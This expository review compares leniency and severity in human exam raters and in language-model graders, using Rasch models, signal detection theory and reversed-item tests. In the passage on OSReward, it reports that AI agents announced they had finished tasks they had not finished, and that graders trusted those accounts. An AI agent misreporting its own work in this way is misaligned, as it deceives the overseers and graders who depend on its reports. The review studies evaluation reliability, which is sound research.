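Markers of legal exams also disagree. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were on average 6.47 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18. This gap includes disagreements about particular answers as well as stable differences in severity between markers. It is also larger than the typical gap between two markers, because it compares the most extreme of 15 or 16 marks.

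### Changes over time and with the stakes

A rater's severity does not appear to be fixed, so an exam board cannot rely on measuring it once and correcting for it from then on. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual severity and consistency were not stable. This made it difficult, though not impossible, to predict a rater's behaviour from one exam to the next. Earlier data became less useful as the membership of the panel changed.

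Overall test results can be stable even when individual raters are not. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes an analysis of a testing programme in several American states from 2016 to 2018. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge measured leniency against responses that experts had already scored, and found that changes in leniency over the three years moved pupils' results by less than one point on the reporting scale. Increases in some raters' leniency may have offset decreases in others', and many of the questions on such tests need no human rater. The effect could still be larger than average for a pupil whose own rater had become more lenient or severe.

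Drift within a session is hard to detect. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested whether a Rasch model could identify raters whose ratings changed as they gained practice or grew tired. The model identified more than half of these raters only when the changes were very large. False alarms were no more common than expected, so a warning from this method is better evidence of drift than the lack of a warning is of stable rating.

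Leniency also depends on what a rating is for. The clearest evidence comes from job appraisals. Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where All the Children Are Above Average*, combined 22 studies and found that ratings for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. The size of this effect may not carry over to anonymous essays, because their raters have much less reason to be generous than a supervisor who has to keep working with the employee.

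Eckes points out that there has been little research on why some essay raters are more lenient than others. He suggests that senior raters may be severe because they feel they should set the standard, and that less experienced raters may give borderline candidates the benefit of the doubt.

### Models in which severity varies

The basic model gives each rater a single severity for all essays and criteria, which is often too simple. One of the two severe raters in the German exam was especially harsh on weaker essays. This rater gave a strong candidate higher marks than the other severe rater did, despite having the higher estimated severity in the model.

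*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) describes three hybrid versions of the model that relax some of its restrictions. In Eckes's example of a hybrid, the steps between marks can differ from one criterion to another, so a 4 for vocabulary may be harder to get than a 4 for overall impression. Researchers can also add a term for particular combinations, such as one rater marking women's essays, which Eckes did to check for gender bias. For the three raters whose results he lists, the average mark differed from the model's prediction by no more than 0.09 points for either sex, and none of the differences was significant.

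The basic model also assumes that raters differ only in severity. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that this treats all raters as competent, however much their pass rates differ. Hierarchical rater models drop this assumption by dividing the process into two stages. The writer's ability determines the essay's true category, and the rater then tries to detect it. Each rater has a severity and a separate discrimination, which is the ability to tell the categories apart.

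Splitting the process in this way also avoids false precision. The basic model treats 20 marks on one essay as 20 independent pieces of evidence about the writer, so each added mark makes the estimate of the writer's proficiency look more precise. But all 20 marks are for the same essay, which the writer may have written on a bad day.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, combine many of these extensions. In their model the point at which a rater moves from one mark to the next is the sum of several terms:

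δ = ε + β + η + τ + γ

Here β is the rater's average severity on one particular item, no longer the difficulty of a criterion. The term η (eta) is the rater's bias towards one particular person, and a rater whose η varies widely is inconsistent. The other terms cover a person's difficulty with an item (ε), the rater's use of each mark (τ) and the difficulty of each step on the item (γ). Each rater and each item also has its own discrimination.

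The dynamic version of the model lets a rater's bias towards a person depend on whom the rater judged just before. For example, a mediocre essay might get a lower mark after an excellent one. The model also lets discrimination change gradually as the rater learns or tires.

A model this flexible needs a lot of data. Mignemi and colleagues recommend against generalizing about raters from a small panel, such as five people, though such panels are common in practice. The added detail does not solve the zero-point problem either. The marks depend on the difference between θ and δ, so adding the same constant to every person's θ and every rater's β does not change the marks. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the simpler many-facet model to language-model evaluation, where the same limitation holds.

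### Adjusting marks or adding raters

Once the model has estimated the raters' severities, researchers can use it to adjust the marks. A fair average is the mark a candidate could expect from a rater of average severity. To calculate it, the researcher enters the candidate's estimated proficiency into the model with the average severity and difficulty, and finds the probability of each possible mark. The researcher then multiplies each mark by its probability and adds up the results.

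One candidate in the German exam was graded by the two most severe raters. The candidate's raw average was 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the fair average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Another candidate had one very severe rater, who gave three 3s, and one very lenient rater, who gave two 5s and a 4. Their biases largely cancelled, so the raw and fair averages were close, at 3.83 and 3.88. Across the exam, using fair averages would have changed the level of 53 of the 307 candidates, moving 41 down and 12 up.

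Eckes concludes that the adjustment prevented the possible misclassification of about one candidate in six. But some of those changes were probably mistakes. With six marks per candidate, the proficiency estimates had standard errors of around 0.8 logits, and one candidate whom the adjustment moved up to level 5 was only 0.36 logits above the boundary. Fair averages are better than ignoring large differences in severity, but they cannot settle borderline cases with so few marks.

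Double marking is simpler and needs no model. If two raters mark each essay, a generous one will sometimes offset a harsh one. In the German panel, the raters' severities had a standard deviation of about 1.4 logits, so the average severity of randomly chosen pairs would have a standard deviation of about 1.0. An essay's mark would still depend a good deal on which two raters it happened to get.

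More raters help further. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, while that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The usual formula for the reliability of an average, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the same result:

reliability of the average of *n* raters = *n* × 0.58 ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.58)

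With two raters, the estimated reliability is 0.73. Few exam boards can afford 17 raters. Averaging also doesn't remove leniency that all the raters share, so every grade could still be too high even with a reliability of 0.96.

Many boards call in a third rater when the first two disagree. If the rule required a gap of two levels, it would not have helped the candidate with the two severe raters, who never differed by more than one. The second rater should also work without seeing the first mark. Nagl cites evidence that seeing an earlier grade influences graders, and if the second rater copies the first mark, the match can be mistaken for independent agreement.

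### Training and benchmark essays

Training can make a rater more consistent, but it rarely brings different raters to the same severity. The German panel is one example, and Eckes cites several other studies with the same result. Giving raters individual feedback has also had little effect. The language-testing researcher Tim McNamara therefore recommended in 1996 that training should aim to make each rater consistent, and that differences in severity should be corrected statistically. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from the manual for the most widely used program for this correction, similarly says that the model treats each rater as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine".

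Pressing raters to agree can do harm, because they may concentrate on superficial features that are easy to agree about, such as spelling, or try to guess their partner's rating. Saal and colleagues cite data in which training raters to avoid halo made their ratings more accurate but lowered the agreement between them. An organisation that measured only agreement would have concluded that the training had failed.

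Another option is to drop inconsistent raters. Bannò and colleagues started with 140 English essays, each marked by the same 80 trained raters. They measured each rater's consistency with infit, a statistic that compares a rater's marks with what the Rasch model predicts for someone of that severity. A value of 1 is ideal, and they accepted values from 0.5 to 1.5. Only 12 raters stayed within these limits for the overall mark and all ten aspects of writing. Keeping only those 12 raised agreement on the overall mark from 0.30 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

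That is a large improvement, but an agreement of 0.58 is still modest, and reaching it required removing 85% of the raters. Infit also does not detect consistent leniency. A rater who is always two logits too generous fits the model very well, because the model allows for severity of any size. Bannò and colleagues therefore calculated fair averages from the 12 remaining raters.

Benchmark essays can reveal leniency that the whole panel shares. An exam board has experts agree on marks for a set of essays, then mixes these essays with the others so that raters can't tell them apart. If a rater's marks on the benchmark essays rise above the experts' marks, the supervisor can retrain the rater or have someone else re-mark the work. If every rater's marks rise, the panel as a whole has become more lenient. Nagl lists such hidden scripts among the usual safeguards in high-stakes testing, along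 with independent double grading and a procedure for resolving disagreements. Nagl also reports that the NextGen bar exam for American lawyers is adopting similar safeguards.

*The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide test of reading and writing in which raters marked the first year's papers again in the second year. Because the papers are unchanged, higher marks the second time mean that the raters have become more lenient, and the analysts can adjust the second year's results accordingly. This keeps the two years comparable, but if the first year's raters were too generous, the adjusted results will be too high as well.

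## Leniency in yes/no verdicts by language models

Human labels can serve as a reference for checking a grader, as benchmark essays do for a panel of raters. At a stated base rate, meaning the share of items labeled yes, a grader is lenient if most of its errors against the labels are wrongful yeses. Equivalently, its yes rate is above the base rate, because wrongful yeses raise the yes rate and wrongful noes lower it by the same amount per error.

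The definition has to include the base rate because the same grader can be lenient on one set of answers and severe on another. The invented grader in the table of verdicts, with a true-positive rate of 96% and a true-negative rate of 50%, becomes severe once more than about 92% of the answers meet the criterion. Researchers can compare graders tested on different data by calculating what each would do at a base rate of 50%, where a grader is lenient if its true-positive rate is higher than its true-negative rate.

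This definition describes a grader's errors but not their cause. A grader may accept bad answers because it needs too little evidence to say yes, or because it cannot tell bad answers from good ones.

### A low threshold or poor discrimination

Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. In this theory, an observer gets some amount of evidence for "yes" from each case and says yes when that amount exceeds a threshold. The amounts for good and bad cases overlap, so any threshold produces some errors.

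In the simplest version, the evidence from answers that fail the criterion follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from answers that meet it follows the same distribution moved up by *d*. If the threshold is *t*, then:

true-positive rate = Φ(*d* − *t*)

true-negative rate = Φ(*t*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The distance *d* is the grader's discrimination. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two means, at *d*/2, and a lenient one lies lower. With *z* as the inverse of Φ, a researcher can recover both quantities from the two rates:

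*d* = *z*(true-positive rate) + *z*(true-negative rate)

*t* − *d*/2 = (*z*(true-negative rate) − *z*(true-positive rate)) ÷ 2

For the invented grader, *d* is 1.72 and the threshold is 0.86 below neutral. Raising the threshold to neutral would make the grader reject about 20% of good answers instead of 4%, but accept only about 20% of bad ones instead of half. Even with a neutral threshold, a grader with a *d* of 0.5 would accept 40% of bad answers and reject 40% of good ones, and moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

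Lawrence DeCarlo applied this theory to essay raters in 2005. His model has the two stages of the hierarchical rater models described earlier, and gives each rater one threshold for each step on the marking scale. A lenient rater's thresholds are all low. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has outer thresholds that are far apart. A rater with poor discrimination forms similar impressions of essays from different categories. Essays have no answer key, so the model infers their true categories from how several raters' marks agree. When a grader's cases have human labels, the two formulas above are enough.

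A low threshold could still reflect either a habit of saying yes or generosity towards the answer, and researchers need reversed criteria to tell these apart. The formulas also assume normal distributions. A single pair of rates is not enough to test this assumption, and testing it requires a grader that reports probabilities or one whose threshold the researcher can move.

### A grader that guesses "yes"

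An older model of lenient verdicts does not use degrees of evidence. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), nine language models each answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven language models marked the answers "correct" or "incorrect" against a list of reference answers. Individual human markers agreed with the majority verdict of three markers on 98.5% of the answers they checked, so there was little room for honest disagreement. Most of the graders are now obsolete, but this model of leniency is still useful.

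It assumes that a grader judges an answer properly with probability Pc, and then always returns the right verdict. The rest of the time it ignores the answer and says yes with probability P+. A good answer can therefore receive a yes through proper judgment or through a guess, while a bad answer can receive one only through a guess:

true-positive rate = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

1 − true-negative rate = (1 − Pc) × P+

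Subtracting one equation from the other gives Pc, and dividing the rate of wrongful yeses by 1 − Pc gives P+:

Pc = true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

P+ = (1 − true-negative rate) ÷ (2 − true-positive rate − true-negative rate)

A grader with a true-positive rate of 0.96 and a true-negative rate of 0.25 has a Pc of 0.21 and a P+ of about 0.95. Under this model, the grader properly judges about one answer in five and approves nearly all the others regardless of whether they are correct.

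Both quantities also mean something if the grader never guesses. Pc is the fraction of a true difference between two systems that remains in their scores, which was 0.46 for the invented grader. P+ is the share of wrongful yeses among the errors at a base rate of 50%. It is also the base rate at which a grader changes from lenient to severe, since the equations imply that:

yes rate − base rate = (1 − Pc) × (P+ − base rate)

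Thakur and colleagues estimated a P+ of 0.69 to 0.99 for ten of their eleven graders. They compared these values with 0.5 and concluded that language models tend to say yes when in doubt. But human markers had accepted about 70% of the answers, so on these data a grader is lenient only if its P+ is above 0.70. GPT-4 Turbo had a P+ of 0.69, and it gave seven of the nine models lower scores than the human markers did. The remaining grader, JudgeLM, has a published P+ of 0.19, which is probably a mistake, because with that value its scores should have averaged about 16 points below the human ones, but they averaged 5 points above.

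The model has two equations and two unknowns, so it fits any grader that does better than chance, and a good fit is no evidence that the grader guesses. Thakur and colleagues checked their estimates by showing that Pc had a correlation of 0.98 with Scott's pi, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. But both numbers come from the same verdicts, so the correlation doesn't test the model's assumptions either. The model requires that Pc be the same for good and bad answers and that the guesses not depend on the answer.

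Their error analysis counts against that last requirement. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that were incomplete. For example, one answer to a question about the Tudor monarchs gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. A grader that guessed at random would reject both kinds of answer equally often, about 91% of the time. Signal detection theory explains the difference better, because a near miss provides more evidence for "yes" than a plainly wrong answer.

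The earlier experiment with worked examples about videos fits the guessing model better. When most of the examples in the prompt had the verdict "yes", the grader's P+ rose from 0.55 to 0.92, while its Pc stayed between 0.17 and 0.18. Under the signal detection model, its discrimination would have had to nearly double, from 0.43 to 0.84, which seems an odd effect for unbalanced examples to have. But the experiment had only 200 answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

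### High acceptance of bad answers

*Beyond Consensus* still provides the clearest case of lenient grading. Fourteen language models, the newest from 2025, wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then graded the feedback from all fourteen as valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting an item as invalid if it suggested a wrong correction or referred to code the student had not written. Most of the graders had true-positive rates above 96%, but their true-negative rates were typically below 25%.

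Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. A grader that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The true-negative rates are also based on roughly 450 invalid items, compared with about 5,500 valid ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with a true-negative rate of 53.5% and a true-positive rate of 83.8%. It still accepted nearly half of the invalid feedback, but by the definition above it was severe on these data, because it wrongly rejected about 15% of all items and wrongly accepted only 3.5%. If half the items had been valid, it would have been lenient. The largest error any grader made in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was also on the severe side, with an estimate of 75.2% against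 a human figure of 92.8%.

Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was a better grader than the rest depends on the model of its errors:

| | Typical grader (0.96 and 0.25) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pc | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| P+ | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Discrimination, *d* | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Threshold relative to neutral | −1.21 | −0.45 |

Under the guessing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers properly almost twice as often as the typical grader. Signal detection theory instead implies that it was no better than the typical grader at telling valid from invalid feedback and only had a higher threshold for accepting feedback. If so, raising the other graders' thresholds could have made them perform like Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none would have become a good grader. With neutral thresholds, they would still have accepted about 30% of the invalid feedback and rejected about 30% of the valid feedback. The published rates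 are not enough to show which account is correct.

Combining the graders did not remove their leniency. A majority vote among all fourteen rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

Graders have improved since then, but wrongful yeses are still common in some tasks. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as graders on recordings of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Each grader read the agent's actions and stated reasoning, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people labelled each of the 1,019 recordings, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had succeeded in 43% of the recordings.

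Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate grader, accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and rejected 88.9% of the failed ones. Qwen3-VL-30B, the least accurate, accepted 99.8% and rejected 46.3%. Across all the graders, wrong yes verdicts outnumbered wrong no verdicts three to one, and the ratio was still about two to one among the strongest graders. Accepting an unfinished task accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

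Sun and colleagues add that this was the most common error for every grader, making up at least 48% of each one's errors. Their table does not support this claim for all of them. The strictest grader accepted only 73.0% of the successful runs and rejected 92.2% of the failed ones, so at this base rate wrongful acceptances of every kind made up about 28% of its errors. The graders were lenient as a group, although a few were not.

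The gap widened on 284 difficult recordings, most of which the human labellers had disagreed about. Only 30% of these runs had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on just under 70% of them, no better than a grader that always said no, although it was about equally accurate on successes and failures. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.8% of the successes and 98.5% of the failures, so its verdicts contained almost no information about which runs had succeeded. It may still have had some ability to tell them apart, hidden by a very low threshold for accepting a run.

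Sun and colleagues tried to separate the two causes, poor discrimination and poorly placed thresholds, but only for ratings of how well a successful run had gone. They used the AUC, the chance that a better case receives a higher score than a worse one, which is 50% for a grader that cannot tell them apart. The graders generally ranked the runs better than they assigned levels to them, which Sun and colleagues attribute to poorly placed thresholds. But the best AUC was only 66.7%, so poor discrimination must also be part of the explanation. These ratings also do not show where the thresholds for pass/fail verdicts lay.

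### What graders wrongly accept

Graders wrongly say yes to some kinds of bad answers more often than others. In the *OSReward* recordings, many of these errors came from runs in which the agent announced that it had finished when it had not. Changing which screenshots the grader saw altered 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same grader with some randomness did. Removing the agent's written actions and reasoning altered 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average. Graders evidently relied more on the agent's account than on the screen. Essay raters don't make a closely equivalent error, because essays do not usually come with the writer's assessment of their quality.

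Graders also wrongly say yes to partly successful answers. Peng and colleagues examined the errors of leading graders on research reports and coding transcripts, and found that graders often treated fragments of the required evidence as enough. GPT-4 Turbo made a simple version of this error when it accepted incomplete answers in the trivia study. A low threshold could naturally explain these errors, since the answers do contain something that counts towards a yes. But Peng and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which a grader required particular wording or an explanation that was not in the criterion.

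The experiment with prompts gives some evidence about graders' thresholds. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which weights both kinds of error equally. On coding transcripts, an instruction to require explicit and complete satisfaction raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points, and an instruction to accept equivalent wording lowered it by 5.2. A grader whose threshold was too low would be expected to show this pattern. For the stronger Kimi K2.6, the strict instruction lowered balanced accuracy by 9.2 points and the flexible one by 2.5, so its original threshold was probably about right. The experiment used a fifth of the benchmark, or around 170 coding cases, so even large changes are somewhat uncertain.

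Sometimes the grader checks for the wrong thing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and no explanation. On a sample of the chemistry answers described earlier, Jev accepted 61.1% of those that failed a criterion and rejected 9.9% of those that met one. Adding general definitions of "met" and "unmet" to the question reduced wrongful acceptances to 34.9% and left wrongful rejections almost unchanged at 9.7%. A higher threshold for acceptance alone would have increased wrongful rejections, whereas the definitions improved Jev's discrimination, raising *d* from about 1.0 to 1.7.

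The largest improvement was on the criterion "Explaining sentence 2: any additional energy becomes kinetic energy", where accuracy rose by 43.2 points over the full set of answers. Without the definitions, the grader has no instruction to check whether the student wrote this. It might answer yes because the statement is true, which would look like leniency in a table of verdicts. But on answers to health questions, the definitions raised Jev's accuracy by only one point and lowered that of a similar classifier, Perplexity's Decider, by 7.6 points.

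Even with the definitions, Jev made 116 wrongful acceptances and 47 wrongful rejections on the chemistry sample. The researchers tried to correct this by choosing a new probability threshold on separate training answers. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.58 worked best on those answers, but it lowered accuracy on the sample from 80.1% to 78.9%. A higher threshold may therefore not improve accuracy, even when wrongful acceptances outnumber wrongful rejections by more than two to one.

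Thakur and colleagues gave their graders fake answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", whatever the question. Llama 2 70B, which did fairly well on real answers, marked many of these as correct. They suggest that the model may have lost track of its task and evaluated one of the reference answers instead, in which case the error came from neither generosity nor a habit of agreeing.

### Graders that lean in different directions

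When two graders disagree, one is often more lenient than the other. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of AI research systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked reports from three systems against the same 931 criteria. They disagreed on about 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the yes verdict in 452 of those cases. Equally lenient graders would each give the yes verdict in roughly half of their disagreements, so Gemini 3 Flash was clearly the more lenient.

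Without human verdicts, this does not show which grader was wrong. In a separate test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with reference labels, Gemini 3 Flash scored the conversations 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. That makes leniency more plausible, though most of the criteria in that test had several levels. The gap between the two graders also varied by the system they graded, with 15 points on OpenAI's and 4 points on Grok's.

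Whether a grader is lenient or strict can also depend on the task. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict with coding transcripts, where it often treated optional steps as required, but lenient with research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient with the transcripts but strict about facts and formatting in the reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient with both. The three models made largely different errors, which overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on transcripts.

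The strongest evidence against a general tendency to say yes comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. In September 2026, the researchers gave three language models the same criteria and compared the verdicts with human labels. The table shows results for 819 verdicts about the chemistry answers, where the base rate was 59.5%, and 406 verdicts about chatbot replies to health questions, where it was 53.7%. The discrimination and threshold values come from the formulas above.

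| | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Discrimination, *d* | Threshold relative to neutral | Yes rate minus base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemistry** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.2% | 69.9% | 1.48 | −0.22 | +2.2 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 78.9% | 1.45 | +0.08 | −6.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.8% | 69.6% | 1.58 | −0.28 | +3.9 points |
| **Health** | | | | | |
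| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.6% | 83.0% | 1.20 | +0.36 | −13.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.2% | 77.7% | 1.65 | −0.06 | +0.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.6% | 76.1% | 1.44 | −0.01 | −1.5 points |

On the chemistry answers, the three graders had nearly the same discrimination and differed mainly in their thresholds. GPT-5.6 Luna was slightly lenient on these answers but clearly severe on the health replies, where it rejected 40% of the cases that met the criterion. None of the three came close to the combination of 96% and 25% that *Beyond Consensus* reports. These models are newer than the ones in that paper and the tasks are different, so it isn't possible to tell which difference matters more.

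When the criteria had several levels instead of two, the same language models were mostly harsher than people, giving lower levels on average in six of seven sets of material. The difference was largest for essays by learners of English, at 0.8 to 1.3 levels on a five-level scale. The human raters had trained on essays by such learners, while the models had only the written descriptions, which called the top level "native-like facility". The models may therefore have compared the essays with native speakers' writing instead of other learners'. In any case, a model that is severe on a five-level scale may still be lenient in yes/no verdicts.

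A more direct test compared two yes/no criteria on the same 72 replies, taken from conversations in which one speaker was supposed to draw on a given fact. The criteria were whether the reply was understandable and whether it used the fact well. All the graders were too lenient about understandability, and none was right on more than about a third of the 23 replies that people had marked as not understandable. For 18 replies no fact had been supplied, yet people marked all 18 as using the fact well. The three language models each rejected 12 or 13 of these, and Jev rejected 16, but Perplexity's Decider mostly agreed with the people.

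A grader that said yes regardless of content, or that had one low threshold for everything, would have been too generous on both criteria. The graders may instead have read the criteria more literally than people did. The instruction for "understandable" was to ignore whether a reply was otherwise well formed, but people still failed replies that contradicted themselves. And when there was no fact to use, a grader could reasonably answer that the reply hadn't used one.

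## Testing language models with reversed items, criteria and scales

Reversed wording can distinguish a habit of saying yes from low standards. Researchers first tried it on language models that filled in questionnaires or answered yes/no questions, and have recently begun trying it on models used as graders.

### Models as questionnaire respondents

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 56 language models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait were reverse-keyed. Across people, the average answers to forward and reversed items correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait, as one would expect if people differ mainly in personality. Across models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. A model that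 agreed strongly with "I worry about things" also tended to agree with "I keep my cool".

Under the additive model, and ignoring random error, these correlations give the share of the variance that comes from bias:

share of variance from bias = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

This is 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for the people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the range for the models is still about 78% to 87%.

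Some models were biased towards "agree" and others towards "disagree", so "acquiescence" describes only some of them. Misread negations do not explain the result, because leaving out the reversed items that contained a negation changed the correlations by no more than 0.08. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The ten proprietary models did better. Their bias matched the typical person's on two of the five traits but was about twice the human level on two others.

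These percentages describe differences between models, so a high percentage for bias doesn't necessarily mean the bias is large. It can also mean that the trait hardly varies, and the models' trait scores did cluster near the middle of the scale. A language model has little to report when asked whether it likes parties, whereas a model grading an answer has much more content to base its verdict on.

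Meyer and colleagues also measured reliability, the consistency of answers within a scale, for 29 scales and tasks, most of them about risk-taking. Reliability fell as the share of reversed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 among the models and −0.41 among people. On scales worded entirely or almost entirely in one direction, the models' reliability was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good. On balanced scales it was close to zero or negative. A grader with a strong habit of saying yes could look just as reliable on a rubric in which every criterion describes a merit.

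Earlier work had pointed to a simpler explanation, yea-saying. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people on a 50-item questionnaire. It measured "agree bias" as the average score on the forward items minus the average on the reversed items after flipping, which is twice the *b* of the additive model. A respondent who always strongly agrees would score 4. The human average was close to zero, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is unusual but within the human range. All three models leaned towards agreement, so yea-saying was a reasonable diagnosis based on those three alone.

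### Yes/no questions and the word "no"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* concludes instead that models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Daniel Braun asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. One wording named two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Another asked whether the clause was valid, and others asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that it was valid. In English, replacing the named options with a plain yes/no question increased the answers against the first option by 31% to 203%. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

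His published counts for English do not fit that conclusion well. A model that answered only by content would answer yes to "Do you agree?" exactly when it answered no to "Do you disagree?", so its two yes rates would add up to 100%. A lean towards "no" would bring the total below 100%, and the size of the lean is half the shortfall.

| | First option, both named | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Lean towards "yes" |
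|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 67.1% | 59.0% | +13.1 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.7% | 41.7% | 78.4% | +10.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.0% | 75.3% | 52.7% | +14.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1% | 38.0% | 92.1% | +15.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 41.8% | 56.5% | −0.9 points |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. Braun reached the opposite result because he compared the number of "no" answers in the "disagree" version, where "no" stands for the first option, with the number of times the model chose the *second* option when both were named. The same calculation gives mixed results in German and a lean towards "yes" for all five models in Polish.

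In English, every model accepted the first option less often when it appeared as a proposition to agree or disagree with than when Braun named both options. GPT-4o chose it 63% of the time when both were named, but accepted it about 43% of the time averaged over the "agree" and "disagree" versions. That looks more like severity than nay-saying. It might also be an order effect, since Braun always named the same option first and the models may have favoured whatever came first.

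Braun never asked whether the clause was void. Parikh (2026) objects in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* that because Braun posed the question in only one direction, the design cannot separate agreement from a preference for a particular word.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner separation by testing how models judge other people's actions. Each question described a situation, such as a very dry room, and a person using a tool, such as a humidifier. A fixed rule determined whether the tool would help, and the correct answer was yes for half of the questions about each situation. The researchers asked 16 models whether using the tool was a wise choice, then asked reversed versions, such as whether using it was a mistake.

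GLM-4-32B and three versions of Qwen3.5 answered yes to only 15–20% of the original questions. They also answered yes to only 9–26% of the reversed ones, except for one model on one wording, which reached 43%. These four models were nay-sayers, leaning towards the word "no". Five others, including three versions of Gemma, answered yes to 19–36% of the original questions but to 75–90% of the questions about whether the action was unwise or a mistake, so they consistently judged against using the tool. All nine models would have looked like strict judges on the original wording alone, but only these five resembled severe raters.

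Dong and colleagues checked their method on Jev, the classifier that returns a probability instead of a word. Because Jev doesn't answer in words, it can't favor one answer word over another, and their estimate of its preference was indistinguishable from zero.

### Reversing a grader's criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras ran the corresponding experiment on a grader. They took 1,000 health conversations, each with a criterion written by clinicians, and had two small models, Gemma and Llama, write the answers. Mistral-7B rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged the same answer against both versions. If the two versions are exact opposites, the grader's verdict should change every time.

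| | Answers by Gemma | Answers by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "No" to both versions | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Yes" to both versions | 0.8% | 3.1% |

A grader that tossed a coin would have changed its verdict half the time. But almost all of these failures came from answering no both times, which is the opposite of yea-saying.

A second experiment by Bagaria and colleagues makes the obvious explanation, a habit of saying no, less likely. This time they kept the criterion fixed and reversed the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the same grader judged both. In 37.7% of the 493 pairs, it accepted the first and rejected the second, as it should. It accepted both in 21.7%, rejected both in 22.7%, and accepted only the second in 17.8%.

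By these figures, the grader accepted 59% of the satisfying answers and rejected 60% of the violating ones. It discriminated very poorly between them, with a *d* of about 0.5, but it favored neither accepting nor rejecting. A grader with a fixed habit of saying no would have rejected far more than half of these answers.

Inexact reversals could account for the difference. For example, a criterion might say that the answer advises the patient to stop taking ibuprofen, and the rewritten version that it advises the patient to continue. An answer that never mentions ibuprofen fails both, just as a person of average height is neither tall nor short. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand to confirm that the meaning was reversed, but this kind of gap is easy to miss because the two sentences sound like opposites. The second experiment avoided this gap by using the same criterion for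 both answers.

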